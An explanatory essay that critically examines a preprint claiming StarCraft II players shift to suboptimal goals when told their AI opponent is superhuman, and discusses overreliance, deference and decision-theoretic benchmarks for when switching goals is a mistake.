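# Overreliance on superhuman AI and users' shift to suboptimal goals

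## What overreliance and goal shift mean when the AI is the stronger party

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Researchers usually study it in people who take advice from a system, and usually hope that better-equipped users will notice the errors. The problem changes when the system is better at the task than the person. People then have good reason to defer to its advice, but they may defer too much. A person competing against the system may also give up when they could still have won, even though they had good reason to expect defeat.

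*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) reports that experienced players of StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which opponents build armies and try to destroy each other, stopped trying to win and tried only to last longer after being told that their opponent was an AI with superhuman abilities. They took the disclosure as confirmation that the AI was unbeatable and turned to mini-games that prolonged the match. Much of the evidence comes from synthetic personas (simulated study participants whose answers a language model writes from a character description), so for now the case is better treated as an illustration than as a finding.

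This player's goal shifted from winning to losing more slowly, which is not necessarily a mistake. A new goal is suboptimal if, given the true odds, it is worth less to the person than the one it replaced. She gives up nothing by playing for time if the AI would win every game anyway, but she gives up a real chance of winning if it loses one game in ten to people who keep attacking.

### Where AI now outperforms experts

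A superhuman AI outperforms the best humans, or nearly all of them, at a stated task under stated conditions. It may still be beatable, and mediocre at everything else.

For years the familiar examples of superhuman AI came from games, but there are now possible examples in persuasion and medicine. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in text conversations about British policy questions. The AI moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, and in a later experiment it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In medicine, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for diagnostic work-up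 across 149 primary-care cases, while physicians scored 66.9. The medical result is less certain than the persuasion result, because the scale is exploratory and another leading model, Gemini, scored only 72.1. The persuasion result depends on the conditions. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to messages about as short and as slow as a human's, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Describing AI only as "superhuman at persuasion" leaves out those conditions.

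### Opponents and advisers

An AI can be a person's adviser or opponent. An adviser offers an answer, and the person decides what to do with it. An opponent competes with the person, so its success is the person's failure. Most research has looked at advisers. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, point out that competition against machines has received less attention, although algorithms already compete with human sellers on price and bid against human advertisers.

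Deference means letting the AI's judgement, or a belief in its superiority, replace one's own judgement. For example, a doctor might read an AI's diagnosis and stop thinking about the patient's symptoms. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the philosophical dispute over whether such deference is right. On one view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, the output of a system that reliably outperforms the user should replace the user's own reasons, because mixing those reasons back in can only lower the system's accuracy towards the user's. Lange thinks the output should count as one weighty reason among others, but that users should still defer by default. On his account, they should hold back if the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, if there are signs of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they know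 something that the system plausibly did not take into account.

So even the cautious side of that dispute does not object to deference itself. Lange worries that users will mistake a good record for infallibility, assume the system must already have considered whatever they notice, and stop looking for cases where it has not.

An AI opponent gives the player no answers to adopt, so overreliance means replacing her own judgement with the mere belief that the AI is better. Suppose she sees an undefended base. She could work out whether an attack would succeed, but she assumes that a superhuman player would never leave a base open by accident, so she doesn't attack. Occasionally she will be right, and the base will be bait. But she has let a general description of the AI, written by someone who knew nothing about this base, override specific evidence.

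### Trust and reliance

Studies in this area often ask people how much they trust an AI, which is different from how much they rely on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

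Reliance can also exceed trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about its source. A rise in reported trust is therefore weak evidence that people have started to follow wrong advice, which only their choices can show.

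On Lee and See's account, trust is relevant only when a person depends on an agent to do something that serves her goals, so it hardly applies to an opponent, which works against them. A player may still trust the AI not to cheat, or to play at the level the organisers advertised, but she may resign early or fight to the end whether or not she trusts it in these ways. A trust score from a competitive match therefore needs a lot of interpretation before it can be used as evidence about giving up.

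### Why the ordinary definition fails for an opponent

The usual definition of overreliance applies to AI that acts as an adviser. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as adopting a system's output when the output is wrong, or delegating to the system when delegation is undesirable. The example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking that it fits the symptoms. Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting an output that is right. Both failures are older than current AI. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their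 potential benefit.

Researchers can count these errors in experiments on advisers because they know the right answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect AI advice only 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% of the time when it came with one.

The usual definition of overreliance, accepting a wrong output, is harder to defend when the adviser is very accurate. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure about a case and goes with the AI, and the AI turns out to be wrong, she has over-relied by the usual definition, though it is hard to see what she should have done differently. Fok and Weld call this definition outcome-graded and prefer a strategy-graded one, on which reliance is appropriate if the AI could be expected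 to do better than the person. But their alternative requires an estimate of who is likelier to be right, and people can get that estimate wrong. "Overreliance" is still a useful name for accepting a wrong output, as long as readers don't treat each instance as proof of bad judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become rarer as systems improve, but also harder to spot, because the outputs look more convincing.

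None of this carries over directly to the StarCraft player, because her opponent gives no advice for her to accept or reject. (Chua and colleagues define overreliance as agreement with an incorrect AI, a definition meant for advisers, although the AI in their matches is an opponent.) She can still misjudge how strong the opponent is. Raees and Papangelis list belief in a system's superiority among the causes of overreliance on advice. In a contest, overreliance can come only from that belief, so it means treating the opponent's superiority as more complete than it is.

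Let *p* be the player's true chance of winning if she plays to win, and let *q* be the chance she acts as if she has. She over-relies on the opponent's superiority when *q* is lower than *p*. A player who hears "superhuman" and acts as if she cannot win (*q* = 0) when *p* is 0.1 makes this error. It resembles what Lee and See call overtrust, trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, but involves an estimate of strength instead of trust. Whether the error harms her depends on what a win is worth to her and on what she does instead. She can also make the opposite error, overconfidence, and keep trying to win a hopeless game. The term "underreliance" is best kept for cases where an AI gives advice.

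The change of definition makes the error harder to observe. Researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice. The player's error is that she didn't try to win a game she might have won, and a recording of the match can't show what would have happened if she had tried. Researchers have to estimate *p* separately, from people who did keep trying. The belief also tends to reinforce itself, because a player who stops trying loses and sees the loss as confirmation.

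### Changes of aim, changes of effort, and what people hear

Goal shift is easy to confuse with the discouragement effect, in which people put in less effort because they face a stronger competitor. A discouraged player may still be trying to win, only less hard, while a player who has switched to survival may be working hard at it. Measuring actions per minute would detect discouragement but could miss a goal shift, so researchers need evidence about the goal itself to show that it changed.

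It also needs to say what caused the change, and two causes usually occur together. People may respond to how a strong AI plays, which differs from how a person plays, and to what they were told about it. Ferraz and Houf call a change caused by the system actually faced an opponent effect, and a change caused by the description alone, with the opponent held fixed, an information effect. The player who reads "superhuman" and then loses three bases in five minutes has been exposed to both causes, so we can't tell from her behaviour alone which one made her retreat. The difference matters because an opponent effect is a reason to look at how the system plays, while an information effect is a reason to look at the wording of the description.

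Capability disclosure means telling people how capable an AI is, not only that it is an AI. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system but, as Ferraz and Houf observe, leaves open what else to tell them. Their experiment, a bidding contest with 1,395 participants, suggests that the wording matters. Participants bid less when they read that they might face an AI "trained to play optimally", but the words "an AI" alone had no detectable effect.

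### The order of work

Someone who has to judge a claim like the one about StarCraft players, or decide what to tell such players, does best to start by establishing who the participants were, what they did, and whether anybody observed a change of goal or inferred it from comments. The next step is to set a benchmark for calling the change a mistake, before the results are in. Without one, readers can call any retreat prudent or defeatist, depending on whether they are sceptical or alarmed.

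The benchmark depends on the true odds, so the next step is to measure the AI's real strength under match conditions, against people who are trying to win. Only then is it worth testing the label's effect, by giving different people different true descriptions of the same opponent. Effort and deference need to be measured through behaviour, using what players attempt against an opponent and which answers people accept from an adviser.

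What to tell people about the AI depends on how reliably it wins. If it wins every time, a blunt warning saves them wasted effort. If a determined player can find weaknesses in it, calling it "superhuman" may be accurate and still leave her with a worse idea of her chances than she had before.

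## Checking the StarCraft II study that reported the shift

A single preprint is the source of the claim that players stop trying to win once they learn their opponent is superhuman. Chua and colleagues had a language model answer as imaginary StarCraft II players, and later had 32 real people play against an AI. Both groups rated the AI, but the researchers don't report measuring what either group was trying to achieve. The goal shift is their interpretation, and it is hard to tell what they based it on.

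That doesn't make it false. The study is still worth examining in detail, partly because other researchers could easily repeat its mistakes, and partly because the 32 players may have reacted to the disclosure differently, by finding the AI less fair.

### The claim arrived with the second version

The first version of *Superhuman AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, January 2025) reported results from synthetic personas only. The study with human participants was still a plan with some preliminary analyses. Expert personas who learned that the AI was superhuman came to see its play as legitimate skill and rated it as much less toxic. Some novice personas grew resentful or expected the AI to play flawlessly. Chua, Wang and Yao did not claim that experts gave up on winning.

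Chua and colleagues revised the paper in April 2025. They changed the title, added the 32 players, and changed their account of the experts. In the revised version, experts who would otherwise have tried new strategies against the AI concluded that it was unbeatable. The authors describe the lesser goal in one phrase in the introduction, "mini-games to prolong the game timer before defeat from the AI", and contrast it with the players' original aim of beating the AI. The abstract has a shorter version, in which experienced and competitive players shift to suboptimal goals.

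The persona ratings are the same in both versions, so any new evidence that led the authors to the goal shift presumably came from the human players. But the only results they report from those players are ratings of toxicity, fairness and trust. The wording of the second version's introduction suggests that the shift came from the personas, because the authors describe the experts' change of aim and then add that the human results "matched". They also hypothesize that experts may respond to disclosure with suboptimal strategies, a hypothesis missing from the first version's introduction. A reader can't tell whether they predicted the shift or noticed it afterwards.

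The study doesn't seem to have a later or peer-reviewed version. *Jaymari Chua*, the first author's page in a computer-science bibliography, lists the study only as a preprint, under its original title. The authors announce a public dataset of persona cards, prompts and interaction logs that might settle some of these questions, but it doesn't appear to be available under the name they give.

### Three conditions and a boastful opponent

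Chua and colleagues assigned each StarCraft persona at random to one of three conditions. In the first, the opponent was an AI that seemed to play at a human level. In the second, it was a superhuman AI, with faster actions and strategic advantages, but nobody told the persona so. In the third, the persona faced a superhuman AI and also read an explicit statement about it, for example that it performed far more actions per minute than people do. (Actions per minute is the usual measure of a player's speed, and the authors put the professional norm at around 300.)

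Comparing the second condition with the third does not isolate the information effect, because more than the description differed. The AI sent scripted chat messages before, during and after the match, and in the disclosed condition these included remarks such as "I process game states at superhuman speed". The authors also write that the AI's style of play might shift with the condition, for example towards attacks timed with remarkable precision. A player who behaved differently in the third condition could have been reacting to the description, the chat messages or the style of play.

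After the player had lost a large part of their army, the AI sent the chat message "My strategic analysis indicates a 90% probability of your defeat." The researchers scripted the messages in advance, so the figure presumably didn't come from any analysis of the match. But a player who believed it would put their chances of winning at 10%, whatever anyone had told them about the AI beforehand. If some players did start playing for time, this message explains it at least as well as the word "superhuman" does. Expert personas in the undisclosed condition complained about the same message, so it seems to have been part of both superhuman conditions, and neither one shows how people play when nobody comments on their odds.

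The personas came from Persona Cards, short character sheets modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish to describe AI systems. There are six for StarCraft, two at each of three skill levels. SC2_Novice_1 performs about 45 actions per minute, builds an economy behind strong defences, overreacts to recent losses and rarely departs from an opening plan. SC2_Expert_2 performs about 250 actions per minute, attacks early, spots holes in the opponent's defences and tends to treat early damage as a sign of certain victory. The authors gave these descriptions to an experimental version of Google's Gemini model and had it answer in character.

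The paper describes the procedure as a gameplay simulation, but the model doesn't play in the printed StarCraft example. It gets the character description, a statement about the AI's capabilities, a summary of how the match is going and a reminder of the character's biases, and then has to justify a rating of how appropriate the AI's communication was.

The ratings run from 1 to 5. Toxicity measures how ethically concerning the AI's communication seemed, and fairness measures how well its tactics fitted the norms of the StarCraft community. Trust is harder to interpret because it combines wanting another match with being willing to use the AI's insights to improve one's own play. A high score could come from someone who has given up on this match or from someone who is eager for a rematch.

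### Nobody reported the players' goals

Researchers could detect a switch from trying to win to trying to survive by asking players what they were trying to do, recording whether they attacked when they had the chance, or looking for moves that only make sense as delay. Chua and colleagues planned some of this. They say they tracked early surrenders, abrupt changes of strategy and accusations of cheating, and analysed match logs and post-match interviews. They say disclosure led to fewer accusations of cheating, but give no figures. They don't report how many surrenders or changes of strategy there were or describe any of the mini-games, and nobody in the quoted answers says they had stopped trying to win.

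In fact, the quoted answers lean slightly the other way. A novice persona responds to the 90% message with "I know I messed up, but it's not over yet." An expert persona, in the undisclosed condition, calls it outrageous to declare a match over after one engagement. The study presents two further remarks by expert personas as possible signs of overreliance and underreliance. One says it's one thing to be good at the game and another to be toxic. The other accuses the AI of using psychological tactics. Both read like complaints about the AI's manners, and it takes a good deal of interpretation to infer from them how the speaker would play.

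The main results table includes one behavioural measure relevant to the question, session length. Matches should run longer if players have any success in prolonging losing ones, and shorter if players simply give up. The authors list session time as roughly unchanged in every condition and at every skill level. I'd count this against the claim if they gave the times in minutes, but they don't, and the columns refer to synthetic personas, for whom it isn't clear what a session was, so the result is very weak evidence either way.

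The human evidence for overreliance is a single sentence where the authors write that participants relied excessively on the system because of the disclosure statement. They report no measure of reliance, and it isn't obvious how to measure reliance on an opponent.

The authors call their AI "pro-level", which is weaker than superhuman, and elsewhere describe human trials against an agent with capped speed and standard early attacks. They don't say how often it won, so even if some players did play for time, readers can't tell from the paper whether that was a mistake.

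### How much the prompts built in

Chua and colleagues ran a second experiment in which novice and expert personas talked to a chat assistant instead of facing an opponent. They told only half of the personas that the assistant had superhuman capabilities. Its answers contained factual errors, subtle bias or condescension. With disclosure, novices' trust rose from 3.50 to 4.45 and experts' fell from 2.05 to 1.35. These changes roughly cancelled out, so disclosure had no reliable effect on trust overall. Novices who were told of the capabilities also found the assistant fairer and less toxic, while experts who were told found it less fair and more toxic.

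The prompts cast doubt on whether this result is about expertise. The paper gives an example prompt for each of the four combinations and presents the set as the complete instructions for running the experiment. Each prompt includes a line about how the character tends to react to AI, and that line changes with the disclosure.

| Persona | Told nothing about the assistant | Told that it is superhuman |
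|---|---|---|
| Novice | Generally trusts it unless an error is too obvious | Inclined to believe claims of advanced AI despite some inaccuracies |
| Expert | Scrutinises AI thoroughly and has demanding standards | Becomes particularly critical when an AI claims to exceed humans |

So the model produced the finding by following the instructions for the disclosed condition, which told it to act as either a novice who believes claims of superhuman ability or an expert who resents them. The assistant's mistakes also differ between the examples. The uninformed novice sees it name the wrong person as first to reach the South Pole, while the informed expert sees an error that contradicts its claims to be superhuman. A second novice, LLM_Novice_2, is described as sceptical and cautious on its card but as "quick to trust authority" in the example prompt that tells it the assistant is superhuman.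 Perhaps all this was balanced in the actual runs. If the prompts were used as printed, though, we can't learn much about disclosure from the difference between novices and experts.

The chat arm was better suited to detecting overreliance, because the researchers knew which errors the assistant made and could have counted how often personas accepted them. The researchers report that novices became more accepting of flawed answers, and quote one saying "If it's as advanced as they say, I'm sure it's got its reasons." But they give only ratings, not the rate at which personas accepted errors.

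The StarCraft prompts seem less leading. The general description of novices includes loss aversion, which the authors define as putting avoiding losses ahead of making gains. This is close to playing for survival. But the claim about changed goals concerns experienced players, and the expert cards describe people who look for weaknesses and exploit them. If anything, a model following those cards should keep attacking.

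A further step probably inflated the effects in both arms. After generating a persona's first answers, the authors checked that it had taken in the disclosure by asking, for example, whether it believed its opponent was superhuman and why. If the persona seemed confused or contradicted its character, they discarded the run and generated new ones until the answers were consistent. A persona that simply doubted the claim might well have failed this check. This would be like dropping human participants who didn't believe the label, who are also the least likely to give up because of it. The results therefore estimate the reactions of people who believe the label, but a designer deciding on a warning needs to know how all users would react.

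### Ratings that contradict the text

Even taken at face value, the StarCraft ratings don't support everything that Chua and colleagues conclude from them. They write that expert personas trusted the AI significantly less under disclosure, and use this to argue that experts may under-rely on it. But the mean trust ratings they report for experts rise from 1.70 to 4.35. They give the same test statistic with the claim and with the means, so they most likely misread its minus sign, which only reflects the order of subtraction. They also write in one place that experts found the disclosed AI less fair, and in another that novices did, but both groups' fairness ratings rose, from 1.55 to 3.45 for experts and from 1.85 to 3.65 for novices.

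The results table has deeper problems. For the undisclosed superhuman AI, the toxicity entry at every skill level is an increase of 0.5 over the human-level condition. According to a footnote, this is not a measurement but an increase the authors expected from the chat experiment. It is also impossible for the experts, who gave the human-level AI 5.00 in the same table, on a scale that stops at 5. The table also shows the intermediate personas' ratings of trust and fairness falling under disclosure, but in the text the authors pool these personas with the novices and report a large rise.

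The speed figures are odder still. In the table, actions per minute are about 300 higher than in the human-level condition when the AI is superhuman and undisclosed, but no higher when it is superhuman and disclosed. If these are the AI's actions, the "superhuman" opponent in the disclosed condition was no faster than the human-level one. If they are the player's, novices who normally manage about 40 played at a professional's pace in the undisclosed condition. I suspect a mistake in the table, but readers still can't be sure what the personas' opponents were supposed to be like.

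The most important ambiguity is which AI served as the baseline. The experts' toxicity score of 5.00 belongs to the human-level AI in the table but to the undisclosed superhuman AI in the text. The fairness and trust scores reported only as "no disclosure" are ambiguous in the same way. If the table is right, experts' trust rose from 1.70 with a human-level opponent and no disclosure to 4.35 with a superhuman opponent and disclosure, so both the opponent and the information changed. If the text is right, the comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of disclosure.

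The study's p-values don't resolve these problems. The reported statistics are consistent with 20 generated answers per group, but those answers come from only a handful of character cards. Running the prompts more often would shrink the p-values further without adding any players. The answers also vary very little. Every expert persona without disclosure gave toxicity the maximum score, so the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was zero. This low variation is why the study's standardised effects are between 3 and almost 6, when psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

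### What the 32 players can show

The human participants included people new to StarCraft II and experts who ranked in the top 10% of their region in similar strategy games. The authors say they randomly assigned people to disclosure or non-disclosure, but they report results for three conditions and three skill levels. The participants' average ratings are below, alongside the personas'.

| Rating and skill level | Personas, no disclosure | Personas, disclosed superhuman AI | People, human-level opponent | People, undisclosed superhuman AI | People, disclosed superhuman AI |
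|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, novice | 1.85 | 3.65 | not reported | 3.50 | 2.20 |
| Fairness, intermediate | pooled with novices | pooled with novices | not reported | 4.25 | 2.67 |
| Fairness, expert | 1.55 | 3.45 | 2.33 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Trust, novice | 2.45 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 4.80 |
| Trust, intermediate | pooled with novices | pooled with novices | 2.00 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Trust, expert | 1.70 | 4.35 | 1.33 | 3.25 | 4.60 |

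How well the personas predicted the people depends on how we read the ambiguous baseline. If the personas without disclosure faced a human-level opponent, the match on trust is impressive. Trust rose from 1.70 to 4.35 among expert personas and from 1.33 to 4.60 among human experts, and the novice figures are about as close. The persona figures were also published before the human ones, so the match deserves some credit as a prediction. But on this reading we can learn little about disclosure from the comparison, because the opponent changed too.

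Now suppose those personas faced the undisclosed superhuman AI, which is the comparison that matters for deciding what to tell people. Then, at every skill level, the personas found the AI fairer once they knew what it was, while the people found it less fair. Chua and colleagues notice this disagreement and suggest that players may not have felt outright disadvantaged when they didn't know their opponent was superhuman.

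All of these human averages come from tiny groups. Thirty-two people were spread over nine combinations of skill and condition, or about 3.6 people in each. The authors don't report the group sizes, but we can work them out if people gave whole-number ratings. An average of 4.80 then needs at least five people, 3.75 at least four and 2.67 at least three. The smallest groups that could produce all the reported averages and standard deviations add up to exactly 32, the number of participants.

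| Skill level | Human-level opponent | Undisclosed superhuman AI | Disclosed superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Expert | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The novices' fairness rating of 3.50 for the undisclosed superhuman AI is therefore the average of two people's ratings. The reconstruction also suggests that the toxicity ratings came only from the experts, although the authors present them as if they came from all the participants. The ratings are 3.67 for the human-level opponent, 2.00 for the undisclosed superhuman AI and 2.60 for the disclosed one, and only the experts' group sizes fit all three.

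The intermediates' trust in the superhuman AI shows how little such small groups can establish. Mean trust was 3.75 without disclosure and 3.00 with it, a fall of 0.75 points, with standard deviations of 0.83 and 1.41. With four people in one group and three in the other, and the usual correction for small samples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.0. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.6 points, which runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 1.8. The largest possible change on the scale is 4 points, so disclosure might have greatly reduced these players' trust or greatly increased it.

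The fairness ratings are more interesting, because they shifted in the same direction at all three skill levels. Weighting each group by its reconstructed size gives an average of 3.9 for the undisclosed superhuman AI and 2.6 for the disclosed one. The authors report no standard deviations for fairness, so nobody can test the difference properly from the paper. If fairness ratings varied about as much as trust ratings, the difference would be a little more than two standard errors, which is suggestive. But it stood out among many comparisons, so some of its apparent strength is probably luck. I still think it is more likely to replicate than the goal shift.

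A player who thinks an opponent has an unfair advantage might stop trying to beat it, so the fairness result could lend some support to the authors' explanation. The trust ratings fit that explanation less well. Human experts trusted the disclosed AI more than the undisclosed one (4.60 against 3.25), and the trust rating partly measures wanting to play it again. A player can give up on one match and still look forward to the next, and with five experts in one group and four in the other, the difference may be noise. But this is the only result from human experts that bears on motivation, and it doesn't suggest defeatism.

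### What synthetic personas are good for

Chua and colleagues are fairly candid about the limits of their method. They call the persona results preliminary and "hypothesis-generating", and say that synthetic judgements may miss much of how people react, especially when people feel frustrated or betrayed. Human participants showed subtler emotions than the personas, which they say greatly exaggerated toxicity. They also warn that the findings apply only to the disclosures they used, that ratings may not capture what players were thinking, and that interviews or thinking aloud during play might do better. They include almost none of this caution in the abstract. There they also attribute "strategic defeatism" to novices in cooperative scenarios, although the novices in the chat arm responded to disclosure with more trust.

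They argue for using personas mostly on ethical and practical grounds. An experiment on this topic may have to deceive people about their opponent or let a taunting machine beat them, and using a language model instead spares real participants that. Researchers can also vary one trait at a time, such as skill or stubbornness, which is impossible with people, and can easily rerun everything. The authors recommend using personas to prepare an experiment, followed by a study of real people.

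That seems reasonable to me as far as it goes. A run with personas can reveal that a question is ambiguous, or suggest a reaction nobody had thought of, even if the personas are inaccurate. But researchers who use personas to estimate how many people will react in some way, or how strongly, have to specify which people the personas stand for and check them against a sample of those people on the same question. Researchers can't generalise from two invented experts with a few biases each to experienced StarCraft II players. Even an accurate set of personas would only have shown how players describe their reactions. A model that reads a summary and gives a rating isn't under the pressure that affects whether a player keeps attacking when the match is going badly.

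Using personas only for preparation carries a subtler risk, because the pilot results can lead researchers to drop conditions from the real experiment. Chua and colleagues originally planned a much finer set of disclosures, which varied the kind of ability mentioned, how far the AI surpassed people (from marginally to transformatively) and how much technical explanation came with the claim. They cut the list down after several conditions gave largely overlapping results in early pilots. The overlap might mean that people don't care about such differences in wording, but it might equally mean that a language model playing a character doesn't respond to them. Wording did matter to the human bidders in Ferraz and Houf's contest, so it would have been worth testing the finer descriptions on people before dropping them.

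## Deciding when a change of goal is a mistake

Even if a better experiment showed that players who hear an AI called "superhuman" start trying to prolong the game instead of win it, the switch might not be a mistake for all of them. Some might have had almost no chance of winning. To call the switch a mistake, a researcher needs to know what the player originally wanted, how much it was worth to her, how likely she was to get it if she kept trying, and how much the substitute was worth. The ratings of fairness, trust and toxicity that Chua and colleagues collected don't measure any of these.

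### A benchmark for switching

Say a win is worth 100 to the player and a loss is worth 0. If she plays for time instead of trying to win, she is sure to last longer, which is worth 10 to her. If her true chance of winning is *p*, playing to win is worth 100*p* on average, so she should play to win whenever *p* is above 10%. The threshold is the value of the substitute goal divided by the value of a win.

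Now suppose her true chance is 15%, but the label leads her to believe it is 2%. She thinks playing to win is worth 2, so she takes the sure 10 and ends up 5 worse off, on average, than if she had played to win. If her true chance is 2%, she makes the same choice for the same reason, but ends up 8 better off on average.

| True chance of winning | Chance she believes she has | What she does | Result compared with the better choice |
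|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | Plays for time | Loses 5 |
| 15% | 12% | Plays to win | Loses nothing |
| 8% | 2% | Plays for time | Loses nothing |
| 2% | 2% | Plays for time | Loses nothing |
| 2% | 15% | Plays to win | Loses 8 |

In the first three rows she over-relies on the AI's superiority, but this makes her worse off only in the first row, where the threshold lies between what she believes and the truth.

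The threshold win rate above which attacking is the better choice depends on what else each choice brings. If the time a player spends in a game she attacks and loses is worth 4 to her, the threshold falls from 10% to about 6%. If playing for time wins 3% of games, the threshold rises from 10% to 13%. And if the AI plays badly in long games, a player who drags the match out may still be trying to win, in which case she hasn't changed her goal.

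Her chance of winning also changes during the match. It might be 15% at the start and 1% after she has lost three bases, and switching at that point is right regardless of the label. So the benchmark has to use her chance at the moment she switched, which is harder to estimate than the AI's overall win rate.

### What she could have known

A player who has only read the word "superhuman" can't know that her chance of winning is 15%. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people's choices biased only if they gave those people enough information to work out the best choice. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they reviewed, 39 drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, but only 10 of those had given participants enough information in at least one condition. A StarCraft experiment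 would meet this standard if the researchers told players what they earn for winning and for surviving, and how the AI had done against people of their rank.

Switching goals can leave a player worse off without being unreasonable. If AIs that organisers describe as superhuman beat players like her 98% of the time, 2% was a sensible estimate of her chance of winning, and the fault lies with the description, which left out this AI's weaknesses. The estimate would not have been sensible if she had read that this AI loses 15% of such games.

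Hullman and colleagues break down poor performance by where it arises, and their categories fit the player well:

- **Prior loss:** she started with a wrong idea of how often such AIs lose.
- **Receiver loss:** she misread the label, taking "superhuman" to mean "unbeatable".
- **Updating loss:** she understood the label but let it change her estimate too much.
- **Optimization loss:** she correctly put her chance at 15% and played for time anyway.

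Better wording could prevent the misreading, but it wouldn't help a player who knows the odds and still chooses badly. Players may also have misunderstood the task, for example by assuming they earn something for surviving.

### Why trying less hard can be right

Some players will still want to win but put in less effort. Economists often study this with the lottery contest, also called the Tullock contest, in which effort works like buying raffle tickets. A player who puts in effort *x* against opposing strength *y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If the prize is worth *V* and each unit of effort reduces her gain by 1, her expected gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

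One more unit of effort raises the expected prize by about *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)², so she should keep adding effort until that gain falls to 1. Her best effort is therefore the square root of *Vy*, minus *y*, or zero once *y* reaches *V*. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) uses the same formula, but in its model the opponent adjusts too. A much stronger opponent may ease off after the weaker one quits, which makes it worthwhile for the weaker one to return. The table below uses a prize of 100. It keeps *y* fixed, which suits an AI that plays at full strength whatever the player does.

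| Opposing strength *y* | Best effort | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 49 | 21 | 30% | 9 |
| 81 | 9 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A player's best level of effort is highest against an evenly matched opponent. It is 9 against a very weak opponent, because she will probably win anyway, and also 9 against a very strong one, because the gain from more effort would not be worth it. A player whose effort falls from 25 to 9 when she meets a stronger AI may be doing the right thing, so reduced effort alone does not show a mistake.

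She does make an error if she is wrong about *y*. If *y* is 49 but she believes it is 100, she quits and forgoes an expected gain of 9. If she believes it is 81, she puts in 9 instead of 21, which lowers her expected gain by about 2.5. Overestimating a weak opponent can instead make her try too hard. At *y* = 4 the best effort is 16, but a player who thinks she faces 25 will put in 25. A label could therefore make some players try harder and others give up, and an experiment that compared only average effort might find no effect.

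*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) finds the same pattern for overconfident players, who try too hard against strong rivals and not hard enough against weak ones. It also points out that overestimating the effect of your own effort is equivalent to underestimating the effect of your rivals'. Likewise, overestimating the AI is equivalent to underconfidence. If the AI's strength is 49, believing it is 100 has the same effect as believing that your own effort is only 49% as effective as it really is. You therefore can't tell from effort data alone whether a player overestimates the AI or underestimates herself.

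The best effort also depends on how much she minds making it. If she enjoys the game and so minds each unit of effort only half as much, her best effort against *y* = 100 is about 41 instead of 0. Two players with the same correct belief about the AI can therefore both be right when one resigns and the other keeps trying.

People in experiments often put in more effort than is optimal in the model. In *Three-player round-robin tournaments in the lab* (Lauber, March and Sahm, 2026), 138 people competed in groups of three for a prize of 600 points. When matches were lottery contests, the three players should have spent 396 points between them, but they spent 750 on average, more than the prize itself. In a population like that, a label that discourages people may bring their effort closer to the optimum. In another version, whoever spent more won the match. One player should then have given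 up after a certain result in the first match, because even a win would only have led to a final where they would have had to spend too much. Players in that position mostly kept competing. They won 67% of those matches, but people in that role earned less overall than the others.

### Whose goal counts

The values of 100 and 10 describe one imaginary player. In a laboratory, researchers can pay people for wins and for minutes survived, tell them the rates, and judge their choices by those rates. Even then, some people will care about things they aren't paid for, such as learning how the AI attacks, enjoying a long game, or avoiding a humiliating defeat. A player who values lasting longer at 30 is right to give up a 15% chance of winning, while one who places no value on it should go for the win at any odds above zero.

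Researchers may excuse every retreat by supposing that the player valued something other than winning. Players may do the same, deciding after they give up that they never much wanted to win. To guard against this, researchers can ask players, before telling them anything about the AI, how likely a win would have to be for them to pursue it instead of trying to delay a loss. This gives each player's own threshold, so researchers don't have to assign values to dignity or fun. If a player gives a different threshold after being told about the AI, the information has changed what she wants, and perhaps also what she believes.

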